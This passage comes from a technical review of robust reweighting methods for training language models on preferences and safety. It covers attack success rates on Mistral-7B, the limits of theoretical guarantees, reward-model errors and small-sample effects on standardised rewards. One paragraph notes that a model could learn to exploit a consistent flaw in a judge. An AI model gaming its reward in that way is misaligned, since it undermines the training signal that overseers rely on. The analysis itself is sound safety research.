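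The results depended heavily on the strength of the reweighting. On Mistral-7B, the best radius was about 0.1, and larger values made the model less safe. A fixed penalty on reweighting gave an attack success rate of 53.6 percent, compared with 44.1 percent without reweighting and 20.6 percent when optimising the penalty at every step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising difficult training examples does not guarantee protection against substantially different attacks.

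### How far the earlier guarantees apply

Duchi and Namkoong's certificate requires independent examples from a fixed distribution. DPO on a fixed collection of pairs can nearly meet this condition, but the certificate would then bound only the loss on comparisons between existing answers, whereas users see new ones. In online training, the distribution of answers changes whenever the model does, so the condition fails.

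Sahu and Wells deal with this by proving a guarantee for each round, and with high probability these guarantees hold for all rounds at once. Each one limits how far the parameters estimated from n examples can be from those that unlimited data from the same round would give. For Wasserstein and KL sets, the square of this distance shrinks in proportion to d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. They conclude that robustness does not make estimation statistically harder, but this is true only of the rate, because the constant for KL can grow exponentially with the size of the losses. This fits Li's finding that KL worst cases are hard to estimate. For chi-square, their most successful version, they only conjecture the faster d/n rate.

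The theorem also assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the model is log-linear, meaning that the logarithms of its answer probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Jian and Yang make a similar assumption about the model. Their bound on the distance between the estimated and ideal parameters shrinks as the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from that group. Neither theorem covers the deep networks used in the experiments.

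In language-model training, too, reweighting cannot help with cases that are missing from the data. In online training, these include any failure that the model does not happen to generate during training, even if it would occur regularly in a service that generates millions of answers a day.

Even if training optimised the worst case over the data perfectly, errors in the reward would remain. If a reward model scores a harmful answer highly, reweighting the data does not correct that score. Sahu and Wells allow for errors in the reward differences only if they average to zero, which excludes a consistent preference for, say, long answers. A label adversary allows for a limited probability of error on each pair, but the user must choose that limit.

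Montero and colleagues tested a related risk by replacing the judgements on one criterion with coin flips. SoftMin gave that criterion 1.19 times the weight it would have had under equal weighting, and using only the lowest score gave it 2.10 times. HealthBench scores changed by less than 0.01. But these errors were random, so the model could not learn to exploit them as it might exploit a consistent flaw in a judge.

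Small samples are also a problem for methods that compare answers to the same prompt. RVPO calculates the variance between criteria using every criterion's score for each answer, but it standardises each score using only 16 answers in the medical experiments and 4 in the tool experiments. If scores are normally distributed, the typical error in the estimated standard deviation is about 18 percent with 16 answers and 39 percent with 4.

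Pass-or-fail criteria make the effect of small samples easier to see. If one answer in 16 fails, its standardised score is nearly −4, but if half of them fail, each failure scores about −1. If all 16 fail or all 16 pass, the standard deviation is zero and every answer gets a score of 0, so the criterion provides no training signal. A failure that occurs in 1 percent of answers is absent from 85 percent of groups of 16 and 96 percent of groups of 4, and the penalty has no effect on it in those groups.
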